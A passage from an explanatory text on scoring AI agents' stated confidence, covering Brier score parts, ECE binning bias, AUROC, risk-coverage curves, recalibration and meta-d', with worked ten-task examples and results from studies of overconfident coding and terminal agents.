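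For the ten tasks, reliability is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.125. The two success rates, 0.6 and 0.2, each differ by 0.2 from the overall rate of 0.4, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and 0.125 − 0.04 + 0.24 gives 0.325 again.

Two other agents attempt the same tasks and get the same results as the first agent. One always states a probability of 0.4. The other states 0.6 where the first agent stated 0.9, and 0.2 where the first agent stated 0.6.

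| Agent states | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.325 |
| always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 or 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The agent that always states a probability of 0.4 and the agent that states either 0.6 or 0.2 both have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, although only the second gives higher probabilities to the tasks it is more likely to succeed at. ECE alone can therefore give a perfect score to uninformative probabilities. The Brier score distinguishes the two agents.

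The Brier total, however, can favor the less useful agent. It ranks an agent that always says 0.4 ahead of the original agent, whose inflated numbers add more to its score (0.125) than its ability to separate tasks subtracts (0.04). But an engineer who can hand over only five of the ten tasks is better off with the original agent. If she picks the five it rated at 0.9, she gets three successes. With the agent that always says 0.4, she has to pick blindly and gets two on average. So the parts are worth reporting along with the total, or the total with a separate measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

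The uncertainty term also complicates comparisons between systems. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 100 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands in a terminal. GLM-5.2, a large model, had a Brier score of 0.21, and the much smaller Tmax-9B had 0.30. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of attempts and Tmax-9B in 55.1%, which gives uncertainty terms of about 0.20 and 0.25. More than half of the 0.09 difference in Brier scores therefore comes from how often the models succeeded, and the rest from how well they estimated their chances.

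One way to allow for this is a skill score, 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty), which is zero for an agent that always states its overall success rate. The original ten-task agent scores −0.35, and the one that gives probabilities of 0.6 or 0.2 scores 0.17. GLM-5.2 scores slightly below zero. The comparison is demanding, since nobody knows the overall success rate before the test, but it shows that a Brier score of 0.21 is less impressive than it may look.

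### Why ECE is hard to estimate

In the ten-task example, the agent stated only two distinct probabilities, so each had its own bin. Real estimates usually spread over many values, so the evaluator has to decide where each bin begins and ends.

Wide bins let errors cancel. Suppose an agent states 0.61 on 50 tasks and completes 45 of them, and states 0.69 on another 50 and completes 20. If both values fall in a bin that runs from 0.6 to 0.7, that bin has a mean confidence of 0.65 and a success rate of 0.65, and the ECE is zero. In fact the agent was 29 points underconfident on the first group and 29 points overconfident on the second. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, never raise it, and that in contrived cases nearly all of the error disappears. The effect is milder in practice but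 still matters. For an image classifier whose confidence they had already corrected, 15 bins suggested a calibration error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true figure was at least twice as large. (They used the root-mean-square version, and found the same pattern with ECE.)

Using many narrow bins reduces the cancelling but leaves few tasks in each bin, which raises ECE. Suppose an agent states 0.5 on ten tasks and its chance of completing each really is 0.5. It will complete exactly five only about a quarter of the time. If it completes four or seven, the gap counts as miscalibration, because ECE ignores the sign. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.12 in a bin of ten tasks like these, and about 0.04 in a bin of 100.

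These chance gaps add up over the bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent states 0.05 on ten tasks, 0.15 on ten more, and so on up to 0.95, for a total of 100 tasks. Its expected ECE is about 0.10, so an evaluator who didn't know about this effect might report a calibration error of ten points for an agent that has none. Overconfidence keeps the sign of each gap, so chance errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. This makes it more trustworthy than ECE in a small test, as long as the reliability diagram shows no sign that real errors are cancelling too.

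Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Because it grows as the true error shrinks, it can hide part of an improvement in calibration. They also found that with fewer than 500 samples, an evaluator could reliably detect miscalibration only if the error exceeded 10 points, and that detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples. These figures are only a rough guide, since they come from one simulated family of errors and the root-mean-square measure. Still, 100 coding tasks are far too few to tell a well-calibrated agent from a slightly miscalibrated one.

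*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) explains why no formula can solve this problem in general. If an agent can state any value in some range, its success rate could in principle jump up and down between values that are arbitrarily close together, like the 0.61 and 0.69 above but far closer. No finite test can rule this out, so every estimator is badly wrong in some cases, however many tasks the evaluator runs. This result depends on the agent having a continuous range of values to choose from. If the agent states only multiples of 5%, the evaluator can give each value its own bin, so no errors cancel within a bin. The remaining problem is the ordinary one of having too few tasks at each value.

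### Better estimates

The simplest way to improve a binned calibration measure is to give every bin the same number of tasks. Evaluators usually cut the probability scale into bins of equal width, often 15 of them. If an agent rates 80 of 100 tasks above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put those 80 into one bin, where errors can cancel, and spread the other 20 over nine bins, where chance dominates. Ten equal-count bins would hold ten tasks each. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned measure they tried. If an agent repeats a few round numbers, the evaluator should keep identical values in the same bin, even if that makes the counts uneven.

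Roelofs and colleagues suggest choosing the number of bins by starting with two and adding more for as long as the success rate keeps rising from each bin to the next. This method assumes that higher confidence goes with more success, so that a dip is probably noise. The assumption is reasonable for image classifiers trained in the standard way, but less safe for an agent's stated confidence, where a dip might be the fault that the evaluator is looking for.

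Another approach is to estimate the chance gap and subtract it. For the squared version, Kumar and colleagues analyse a correction from meteorology, which replaces each bin's squared gap with:

(cₖ − sₖ)² − sₖ(1 − sₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

In the ten-task data, the correction lowers the squared gap from 0.09 to 0.03 for the tasks rated 0.9 and from 0.16 to 0.12 for those rated 0.6, so the reliability term drops from 0.125 to 0.075. By this estimate, two-fifths of the measured miscalibration would be expected from having only five tasks in each bin. The corrected figure is right on average, which means it sometimes falls below the true value and can be negative when the agent is well calibrated. For ordinary ECE, the evaluator can simulate the chance gap in each bin and subtract it.

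Some measures don't use bins, so a task can't move from one bin to another when its confidence changes from 0.699 to 0.701. One of them is smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023. At each confidence level, it averages the difference between outcome and confidence over the tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose confidence is close to that level. It then averages the absolute values of these smoothed differences.

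Smoothing still requires deciding what counts as "close", and that choice can be wrong, much like a choice of bins. When Roelofs and colleagues tested an older smoothing method, it had the least bias of any method on perfectly calibrated models but by far the most on realistic ones. Smooth and binned figures also aren't interchangeable. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) reports both for six language models. The two are often close, but for one method applied to GPT-4o, binned ECE was 0.997 and smooth ECE was 0.395.

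Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure of squared calibration error that has no tuning parameters. They sort the tasks by stated confidence, multiply each task's error (yᵢ − pᵢ) by the next task's error, and average the products. If the agent is calibrated, the products average out to zero. If the agent is overconfident in some range of confidence, neighbouring errors there tend to both be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it comes close to it when success rates change fairly smoothly with confidence. The basic formula needs an extension to handle ties, which occur when an agent states the same round number for several tasks.

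### Intervals and chance baselines

Any of these scores should be reported with an interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. Suvarna and colleagues, for example, ran each task 32 times and averaged five estimates per task. They then drew a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping each task's estimate and all its attempts together, and recomputed the score. They did this 1,000 times and used the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

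They resampled whole tasks, which matters because attempts at the same task share its difficulty and stated confidence and so are not independent. In the extreme case, where an agent either always solves or always fails each task, 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks amount to only 100 independent observations. Resampling single attempts would then give an interval nearly six times too narrow. To compare two agents in each resample, the evaluator should use the same tasks for both and compute the difference between their scores, since some sets of tasks are harder than others.

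Bootstrapping doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE. Resampling adds noise to already noisy data, so the resampled ECE values tend to be even higher, and the interval for a perfectly calibrated agent may exclude zero. A better way to check whether an agent is miscalibrated at all is to simulate a perfectly calibrated one. The evaluator keeps the stated confidences, draws each outcome at random with the stated probability, computes ECE, and repeats the process.

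The ten-task data allow an exact answer. A calibrated agent that said 0.9 on five tasks and 0.6 on five others would have an average ECE of 0.14, and an ECE of 0.35 or more about 3% of the time. So even ten tasks give fair evidence that the observed agent's stated probabilities are too high, but very little evidence of how much too high.

### Recalibration

If an agent's stated probabilities are consistently wrong, an evaluator can recalibrate them. The evaluator fits a curve that maps stated confidence to success rate on one set of tasks, then uses the curve to correct the agent's estimates on new tasks.

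The simplest way to correct stated probabilities is to replace each one with the success rate of past tasks in the same bin. Using the ten-task record, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.6 and a stated 0.6 becomes 0.2. This method needs many tasks per bin, and the record has only five in each.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with just two parameters, so it needs less data. The evaluator converts the stated confidence p to log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and computes

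corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

with a and b chosen to minimise the logarithmic score on the past tasks. Changing b shifts all the estimates up or down, and changing a spreads them out or draws them together. For the ten tasks the best fit is a = 1 and b = −ln 6, which amounts to dividing the odds by six. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 1.5 to 1, or 0.6. The curve also covers values that the agent has never stated: 0.75 becomes 0.33, and 0.99 becomes 0.94.

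Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probabilities should never fall as the stated ones rise. It fits the step-shaped curve that has the lowest squared error under this constraint. If an agent completed four of ten tasks that it rated at 0.6 but only two of ten that it rated at 0.7, isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both 0.3. It can fit patterns that Platt scaling can't, such as stated probabilities that are accurate up to 0.8 but far too high above that, though it will also fit noise when there are few tasks.

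Recalibration corrects the level of a model's stated probabilities, and the improvement can be large. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network as the correcting curve. It cut ECE from 0.395 to 0.022 for the stated confidence of Ministral-3-8B, an open model, on trivia questions. AUROC stayed at 0.648, so the corrected numbers were no better at picking out the model's wrong answers.

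In the ten-task data, recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.325 to 0.20 by removing the reliability term, but the resolution stays at 0.04. Two tasks that both received 0.9 will both receive 0.6, so recalibration can't help predict which of them will fail. A curve can improve the ranking of tasks only where higher stated probabilities don't already go with more success. For the stated confidence of another model, Gemma-2-9B, on questions about obscure subjects, the flexible curve used by Srey and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.478 to 0.690 because it could turn some high values into low ones. Isotonic regression couldn't have done this because it never reverses the order of the values.

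A low ECE after recalibration may mean very little. Abbasli and colleagues applied Platt scaling to confidence scores computed from token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, this lowered ECE from 0.046 to 0.013, the best figure for that model. But the corrected scores had an AUROC of 0.495, which is chance level, and a Brier score of 0.249, about what a confidence of 0.5 on every question would give.

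Recalibration can also make things worse. In the same experiments, Platt scaling raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.090 to 0.232, even though the researchers had fitted the curve on separate data, as is standard. Guo and colleagues state that all these methods assume the past and new tasks come from the same distribution. A correction fitted on small bug fixes may not hold for large refactoring jobs. If the agent completes only 30% of the refactoring jobs it rates at 0.9, the corrected figure of 0.6 is still twice the true rate. The curve can also become invalid if the model or prompt changes, or if someone balanced the past tasks to contain equal numbers of successes and failures. The evaluator should always score a recalibrated agent on tasks that weren't used to fit the curve.

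A corrected estimate combines the agent's stated probability with what the evaluator knows about the agent's record, so it is no longer purely a self-report. An engineer deciding whether to hand over a task should use the corrected number if she has one, but a researcher measuring how well the agent judges its own competence has to score the number the agent gave.

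## Scoring the ranking of tasks and the decisions that follow

The ten-task agent's ratings were far too high, but their order was still somewhat informative because the agent completed three of the five tasks it rated at 0.9 and only one of the five it rated at 0.6.

### AUROC

AUROC measures that order. Take every pair made up of one task the agent completed and one it failed. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the completed task had the higher stated confidence, with ties counting half. The agent's four successes and six failures make 24 pairs:

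- In 12 pairs, the success had 0.9 and the failure 0.6, which is the right order.
- In 10 pairs, both tasks had the same confidence (six pairs at 0.9 and four at 0.6).
- In 2 pairs, the success had 0.6 and the failure 0.9.

So AUROC = (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from another way to calculate the same number. For each possible cutoff, the engineer accepts only the tasks above it and plots the share of all successes she accepts against the share of all failures she accepts. A cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9 accepts three of the four successes and two of the six failures. The area under the straight lines from (0, 0) through (1/3, 3/4) to (1, 1) is 17/24.

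If the agent lowered every estimate by 0.35, it would state 0.55 and 0.25, each 0.05 from its group's success rate. ECE would fall from 0.35 to 0.05, but AUROC would stay at 0.71 because no pair would change order. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because self-reported confidence can be on the wrong scale and still rank answers well. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found this combination of good ranking and wrong scale in five open models, using confidence computed from token probabilities. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the models' AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 and their ECE from 0.11 to 0.26. On trivia questions, one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, had an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411.

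A high AUROC can depend on very few failures. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer-type decline or depression, and obtained an AUROC of 0.876 over 108 trials. But the model was right 93.5% of the time, so it made only seven errors. Five of those came from a single condition, which had three case descriptions with three prompts each. The AUROC therefore depends heavily on how confident the model was in those seven answers.

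### Accuracy-rejection and risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows the engineer how many failures to expect if she accepts half the tasks, which she can't work out from an AUROC of 0.71 alone. Coverage is the share of tasks she accepts, and selective risk is the failure rate among those tasks. Raising the confidence cutoff lowers coverage, and if the agent's confidence helps predict success, it lowers the risk too. If she accepts only the tasks rated at 0.9, coverage drops from 100% to 50% and the risk drops from 60% to 40%.

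An accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information by plotting the success rate on accepted tasks, here rising from 40% to 60%, against the share of tasks rejected. Norton and colleagues include it among their measures for robots. A robot that rejects a task may have to ask a person for help, so the curve also shows how much each extra request raises accuracy.

Single points on these curves are often more informative than a summary. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.615 for the language model Jais on English questions, using the probability of its chosen option as its confidence. That is clearly better than chance, but when Jais answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, it got 43% of them wrong. On Arabic questions, where its AUROC was 0.595, it got 53% wrong at the same cutoff.

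Evaluators usually summarise the whole risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) compares the AURC with that of a random ordering, whose expected risk equals the overall failure rate at every level of coverage. For the ten tasks, that baseline is 0.6.

Ties make AURC awkward to compute. The agent stated only two confidence values, so its curve has only two real points. Some software still accepts tasks one at a time, taking tied tasks in file order, which could give an AURC anywhere from 0.31 to 0.65 on the ten-task data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends adding a point only where the confidence value changes, and holding the risk constant from zero coverage to the point for the highest confidence value.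 Joining the points with straight lines then gives an AURC of 0.45, compared with 0.6 for a random order and about 0.23 for a perfect one.

AURC also gives great weight to failures at the top of the ranking. A failure on the agent's most confident task counts at every level of coverage, including the lowest, where that task is most or all of what the engineer has accepted. With 100 tasks, a failure in first place adds more than twice as much to AURC as a failure in tenth place. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, compared two methods for flagging doubtful image classifications. One had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but a few confident failures out of 446 gave it a worse AURC than the other. The images behind those failures were ambiguous or mislabeled. Coding benchmarks with faulty tests could produce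 the same distortion.

Their alternative, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the accepted failures by the number of all tasks instead of the number of accepted tasks. It can be computed directly from AUROC and the success rate s:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × s(1 − s) + ½(1 − s)²

For the ten tasks this is 7/24 × 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.25. A random order would give 0.30 and a perfect one 0.18. The last term, 0.18, depends only on how often the agent fails, so AUGRC scores the agent and its confidence together. That makes it suitable for choosing which agent to deploy, but AUROC is better for studying self-assessment alone.

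### From confidence to decisions

The engineer may have no fixed number of tasks to accept. She may just want to attempt the ones that are worth attempting. Suppose a success gains her b, a failure costs her c, and skipping the task does neither. With a probability of success p, an attempt is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

If b = c = 1, she should attempt any task with a better than even chance. The agent's estimates of 0.9 and 0.6 are both above 0.5, so anyone who takes them at face value attempts all ten tasks and ends with four successes and six failures, a total of −2. Recalibration turns the estimates into 0.6 and 0.2. Now only the first five tasks qualify, and their three successes and two failures give +1. (The correction was fitted to these same ten tasks, so the +1 is a little optimistic.)

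AUROC is 0.71 in both cases, so a good ranking doesn't secure good decisions on its own. How much the inflated numbers cost depends on the stakes:

| Gain b | Loss c | Attempt if p exceeds | Total with stated confidence | Total after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.17 | +14 | +14 |

In the last row, success is so valuable that even a 20% chance is worth taking, so the overconfidence does no harm. Overconfidence matters only when the threshold falls between the stated confidence and the true success rate.

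The engineer could also use the agent's numbers without adjusting them and learn from its record to accept only tasks rated at 0.9. This works as long as the gains and losses are the same for every task. When they vary, the threshold does too, and she needs probabilities that she can compare with it.

The payoff from skipping a task is rarely exactly zero. If the engineer would otherwise do the work herself, at a net value of v, the threshold becomes (c + v)/(b + c). With b = c = 1 and v = 0.5, the agent is worth using only if it has at least a 75% chance of success. Norton and colleagues account for this with a measure called risk-averse reward, which adds up separate rewards for correct decisions, incorrect decisions and rejected tasks.

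A total payoff depends on both the quality of the estimates and the quality of the choices based on them, so an evaluator should record each separately. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but turned out badly because those estimates were too high.

### Comparing systems of different ability

AUROC doesn't depend on how high an agent's confidence scores are in general, but it can depend on how good the agent is at the task. Psychologists have studied this problem with signal detection theory, which models a choice between two answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative.

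The theory assumes that each review produces some amount of internal evidence. For positive reviews the amounts follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. For negative reviews they follow a second curve of the same width, centred lower down. The observer answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures ability at the task:

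d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the observer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the z values are about 1 and −1, so the difference is about 2.

Now suppose an ideal observer bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. If d′ is large, it goes wrong only when the evidence lands unusually close to the criterion or just past it, where its confidence is low. Its errors are then easy to pick out. For an ideal observer with no leaning towards either answer, the model implies:

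| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers make perfect use of their evidence. The differences in AUROC come entirely from the difficulty of the task.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A model with a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.80 has a meta-d′ of about 2, so its M-ratio is about 0.67. A model with a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66 has an M-ratio of 1. The first model has the higher AUROC, but its confidence ratings reflect only about two thirds of the sensitivity in its answers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that an M-ratio above 1 means the confidence ratings draw on information that did not drive the answer.

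Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied these measures to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some information. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC rose and fell with d′ across tasks, but the M-ratio did not change significantly. Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the sentiment task.

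When the models did the same task, the correction made much less difference. The two measures gave similar comparisons even on the missing-word task, where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other models. Evaluators who can only compute AUROC can therefore have some confidence in their comparisons, provided the systems do identical tasks.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models changed their decisions when the prompt described one of the two answers as high-risk. In most cases the criterion became more cautious. GPT-5's moved most consistently, to at least 0.6 from the neutral point on the safe side. For an observer with a d′ of 2, a shift of 0.6 from the neutral point would cut false alarms from 16% to 5% but also lower hits from 84% to 66%. The gains and losses from each outcome determine whether that shift is worthwhile.

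The M-ratio rests on the strong assumptions that there are exactly two possible answers and that the evidence for each follows normal curves of equal width. It also takes a lot of data. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each estimate. Nazzal treated the M-ratio as exploratory because there were so few trials and the model got nearly everything right. The correction for task performance is imperfect even in research on people. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures and found that many still depended strongly on task performance and that most gave unstable results when people took the test again. *Measuring metacognitive performance* reports both problems for the M-ratio, though the dependence on task performance was fairly weak.

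The requirement of two answers is the main obstacle for most tests of language models. A coding patch or a free-form answer isn't a choice between two options, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate. If an evaluator treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio ends up near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli (2026) makes this argument in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* against earlier versions of his own paper, which used the M-ratio on trivia questions. The objection also applies to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which builds on M-ratios of this kind.

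His replacement measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how uncertain they are before anyone sees the confidence values. I is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces H. In the ten-task data, entropy falls from 0.971 bits to 0.846, a reduction of 13%. Chance produces some apparent reduction in any small data set, so Cacioli shuffles the confidence values many times and subtracts the average reduction that the shuffled values produce.

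This measure works for any kind of task, but it doesn't compare a model with an ideal observer. It also ranked the four small open models in Cacioli's tests exactly as AUROC did. The most accurate model, Gemma-2, had the least informative confidence, so a more capable model doesn't always have a higher AUROC. Keeping only the half of its answers with the highest confidence raised Gemma-2's accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1%. The base version of Llama 3 gained more, 26 points, but reached only 74.0%. Gemma-2 is therefore the better of the two for someone who just wants correct answers, despite its weaker self-assessment.

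The ranking of the models was also sensitive to grading errors. The original automatic grader had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. When Cacioli fixed the grader, Mistral dropped from first place to third.

### Which score to use

For a coding agent tested on about a hundred tasks, AUROC with an interval is the best available measure of ranking, as long as it is reported alongside the success rate. The curves and payoffs then show how useful the ranking is to a particular user.

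| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Is the agent too sure of itself on average? | Overconfidence |
| Does each stated probability match the success rate? | Reliability diagram and ECE |
| How good are the probabilities overall? | Brier score, with its parts |
| Does the agent rate its successes above its failures? | AUROC |
| How often will it fail if it attempts only its most confident 20% of tasks? | That point on the risk-coverage curve |
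| Which agent lets through fewer failures when nobody has fixed a cutoff yet? | AUGRC |
| What will it gain or lose at known stakes? | Total payoff at the threshold c/(b + c) |
| In a two-answer task with thousands of trials, how much of its evidence reaches its confidence? | M-ratio |

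## Testing language-model agents before, during and after a task

Language-model agents usually predict success far more often than they achieve it. Barkan and colleagues found this in every model they tested on 1,140 Python exercises. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake".

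Kaddour and colleagues found the same result on longer tasks. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and completed 35%, 22% and 27% of them, respectively. Separate runs of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The table gives the mean estimate at each stage, followed by AUROC.

| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeed) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeed) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeed) |
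|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| 25% of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% of the way through | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| Afterwards, ordinary review | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Afterwards, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

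Only one of the 18 mean estimates is below the model's success rate. A sample of 100 tasks is large enough to show overconfidence this large. Chance could easily move a success rate of 35% by nine points either way, but the estimates made before the attempt and in ordinary reviews afterwards were more than 30 points too high. Faulty tests probably explain only part of that gap.

The AUROC figures are much less certain. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than in an ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. But the intervals overlap heavily, even for Claude Opus 4.5, which had the largest difference (0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards). The agreement among the models is weak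 evidence, because three coin tosses come out alike one time in four and the models faced the same tasks. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing these to about ±0.03 would take about 1,600 tasks, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Pro makes public.

### Hard tests and easy tests

How overconfident a model looks depends on the difficulty of the test. People overestimate themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, having registered their analyses in advance. The models answered single questions and stated their confidence in each answer, so the study covers estimates made after answering and does not test agents.

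On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, Llama 3.1 8B stated 89% confidence and got 34% right. The puzzle results cover 86 of the original 230 questions because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

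These question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers also built one, LifeEval, that varies difficulty while the kind of question stays the same. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has reached. It guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for any guess g and margin r:

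P(g − r ≤ age at death ≤ g + r, given sex and age reached)

An evaluator can therefore compare each stated probability with a known one, rather than with a single success or failure. The researchers adopted this scoring rule after registering their plan. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%.

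The researchers calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so on average its confidence hardly changed between the easiest questions and the hardest.

If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, for whatever reason, it will be too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones. This pattern, the hard-easy effect, needs no special psychological explanation. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer is 40 points overconfident on a test where it gets 30% right, and 20 points underconfident on one where it gets 90% right. Overconfidence on tests with different success rates is therefore a poor basis for comparing how well two models assess their own competence.

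Suvarna and colleagues found a much weaker version of the effect on terminal tasks. They tested three models on two benchmarks, the easier TBLite with 100 tasks and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89. The models estimated their chances of success from the task description alone, without seeing the computer they would work on. The table gives the mean estimate followed by the success rate.

| Model | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
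|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | 86%, 73% | 77%, 62% |
| Tmax-9B (9 billion) | 77%, 55% | 56%, 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion) | 80%, 42% | 63%, 22% |

On the harder benchmark, all three models lowered their estimates almost as much as their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. But the estimates varied much less between models than the success rates did. On TBLite, the mean estimates were within 9 points of each other, while the success rates were up to 31 points apart. For one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. There were exceptions, such as a task that Qwen3.5-9B rated at 18% and solved once, while GLM-5.2 rated it at 96% and solved it 29 times. Overall, though, the estimates seem to depend more on how hard a task looks than on which model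 will attempt it.

### Learning from failure

Showing a model its past results might correct its estimates. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their contract experiment. A model received nine offers in a row, each for a Python exercise that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It learned the result of every contract it accepted, and the whole history stayed in its prompt. The researchers drew the exercises from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. (They adjusted the selection for two models released later.)

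The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to make money, earning much more on the ninth contract than on the first. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models didn't always learn more, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. After nine contracts, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%.

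Profits rose although the models had become little or no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve at all, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers. When half of the tasks are solvable, the expected profit per contract is:

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks are solvable and that 32 of those are among the 50 tasks a model rates highest. If the model accepts every task, it earns 50 − 50 = $0. If it accepts only the top half, it earns 32 − 18 = $14, or 14 cents per contract offered. The ranking of the tasks, and therefore AUROC, is the same in both cases. The model earns more only because it declines the tasks it rated lowest.

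Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated estimates did, so it was turning down contracts that it rated above 50%. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. They found the confidence level p at which each model switched from declining to accepting, and assumed that the model was indifferent at that point:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the money earned so far and u(w) is the model's utility at that amount. If a model with no money yet switches at p = 0.7, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Losing a dollar therefore lowers this model's utility more than twice as much as gaining one raises it. By this method, all the models were risk-averse.

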